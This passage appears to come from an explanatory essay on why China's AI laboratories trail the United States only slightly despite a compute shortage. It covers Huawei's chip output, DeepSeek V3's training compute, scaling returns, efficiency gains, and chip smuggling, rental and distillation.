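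The gap is also unlikely to close soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* data sheet projects that the site will have computing power equivalent to 141,000 Nvidia H100 chips in early 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expected Huawei to produce roughly a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. They thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up because export controls limit its most important means of growth. Neither figure compares the two countries' total computing power, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Chinese companies also use its chips.

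China can be only a few months behind the United States with so few chips partly because training one good model doesn't take very many. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or piece of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. If the chips at Horinger ran at 40% of their top speed, they could in principle do that in a little over a day. The shortage matters more as models grow, because a run a hundred times larger would take Horinger about four months and Colossus 2 just over a week.

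Extra computing also improves a model less than people tend to assume. In OpenAI's 2020 study of how language models improve with size, the error in predicting text was roughly proportional to computing raised to the power of −0.05. With 14 times the computing, the error would be about 12% lower. That reduction can still determine whether a model finishes a hard task, but it isn't a fourteenfold difference in ability.

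Improving methods do save followers some computing, as a popular explanation holds, but the saving is too small to explain much. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so a three-month wait saves less than a quarter of it. A follower would have to wait about 30 months to make up a fourteenfold shortage.

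Some of the remaining difference came from the United States. In a newsletter of 29 November, *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, Parekh (2026) listed smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rented in data centres abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation especially helps a company short of chips, because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the expensive experiments.

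Because of the shortage, Chinese laboratories can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers at once, but these limits hardly show in a ranking of finished models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of that year's Shanghai conference, describes scarce computing as a condition that Chinese laboratories now manage rather than a crisis. It adds that part of the burden is the time their engineers spend adapting models to Chinese chips.

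According to Parekh, Washington and the American laboratories moved in November 2026 to block smuggling, foreign rental and distillation at the same time, and the American lead was growing from between three and six months towards nine. That is a commentator's judgement, and Raschka's figure of 93 days can't confirm or refute it, because Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, before such measures could have had much effect. The next few Chinese releases will be a better test of how much China's short lag depended on American chips and models.
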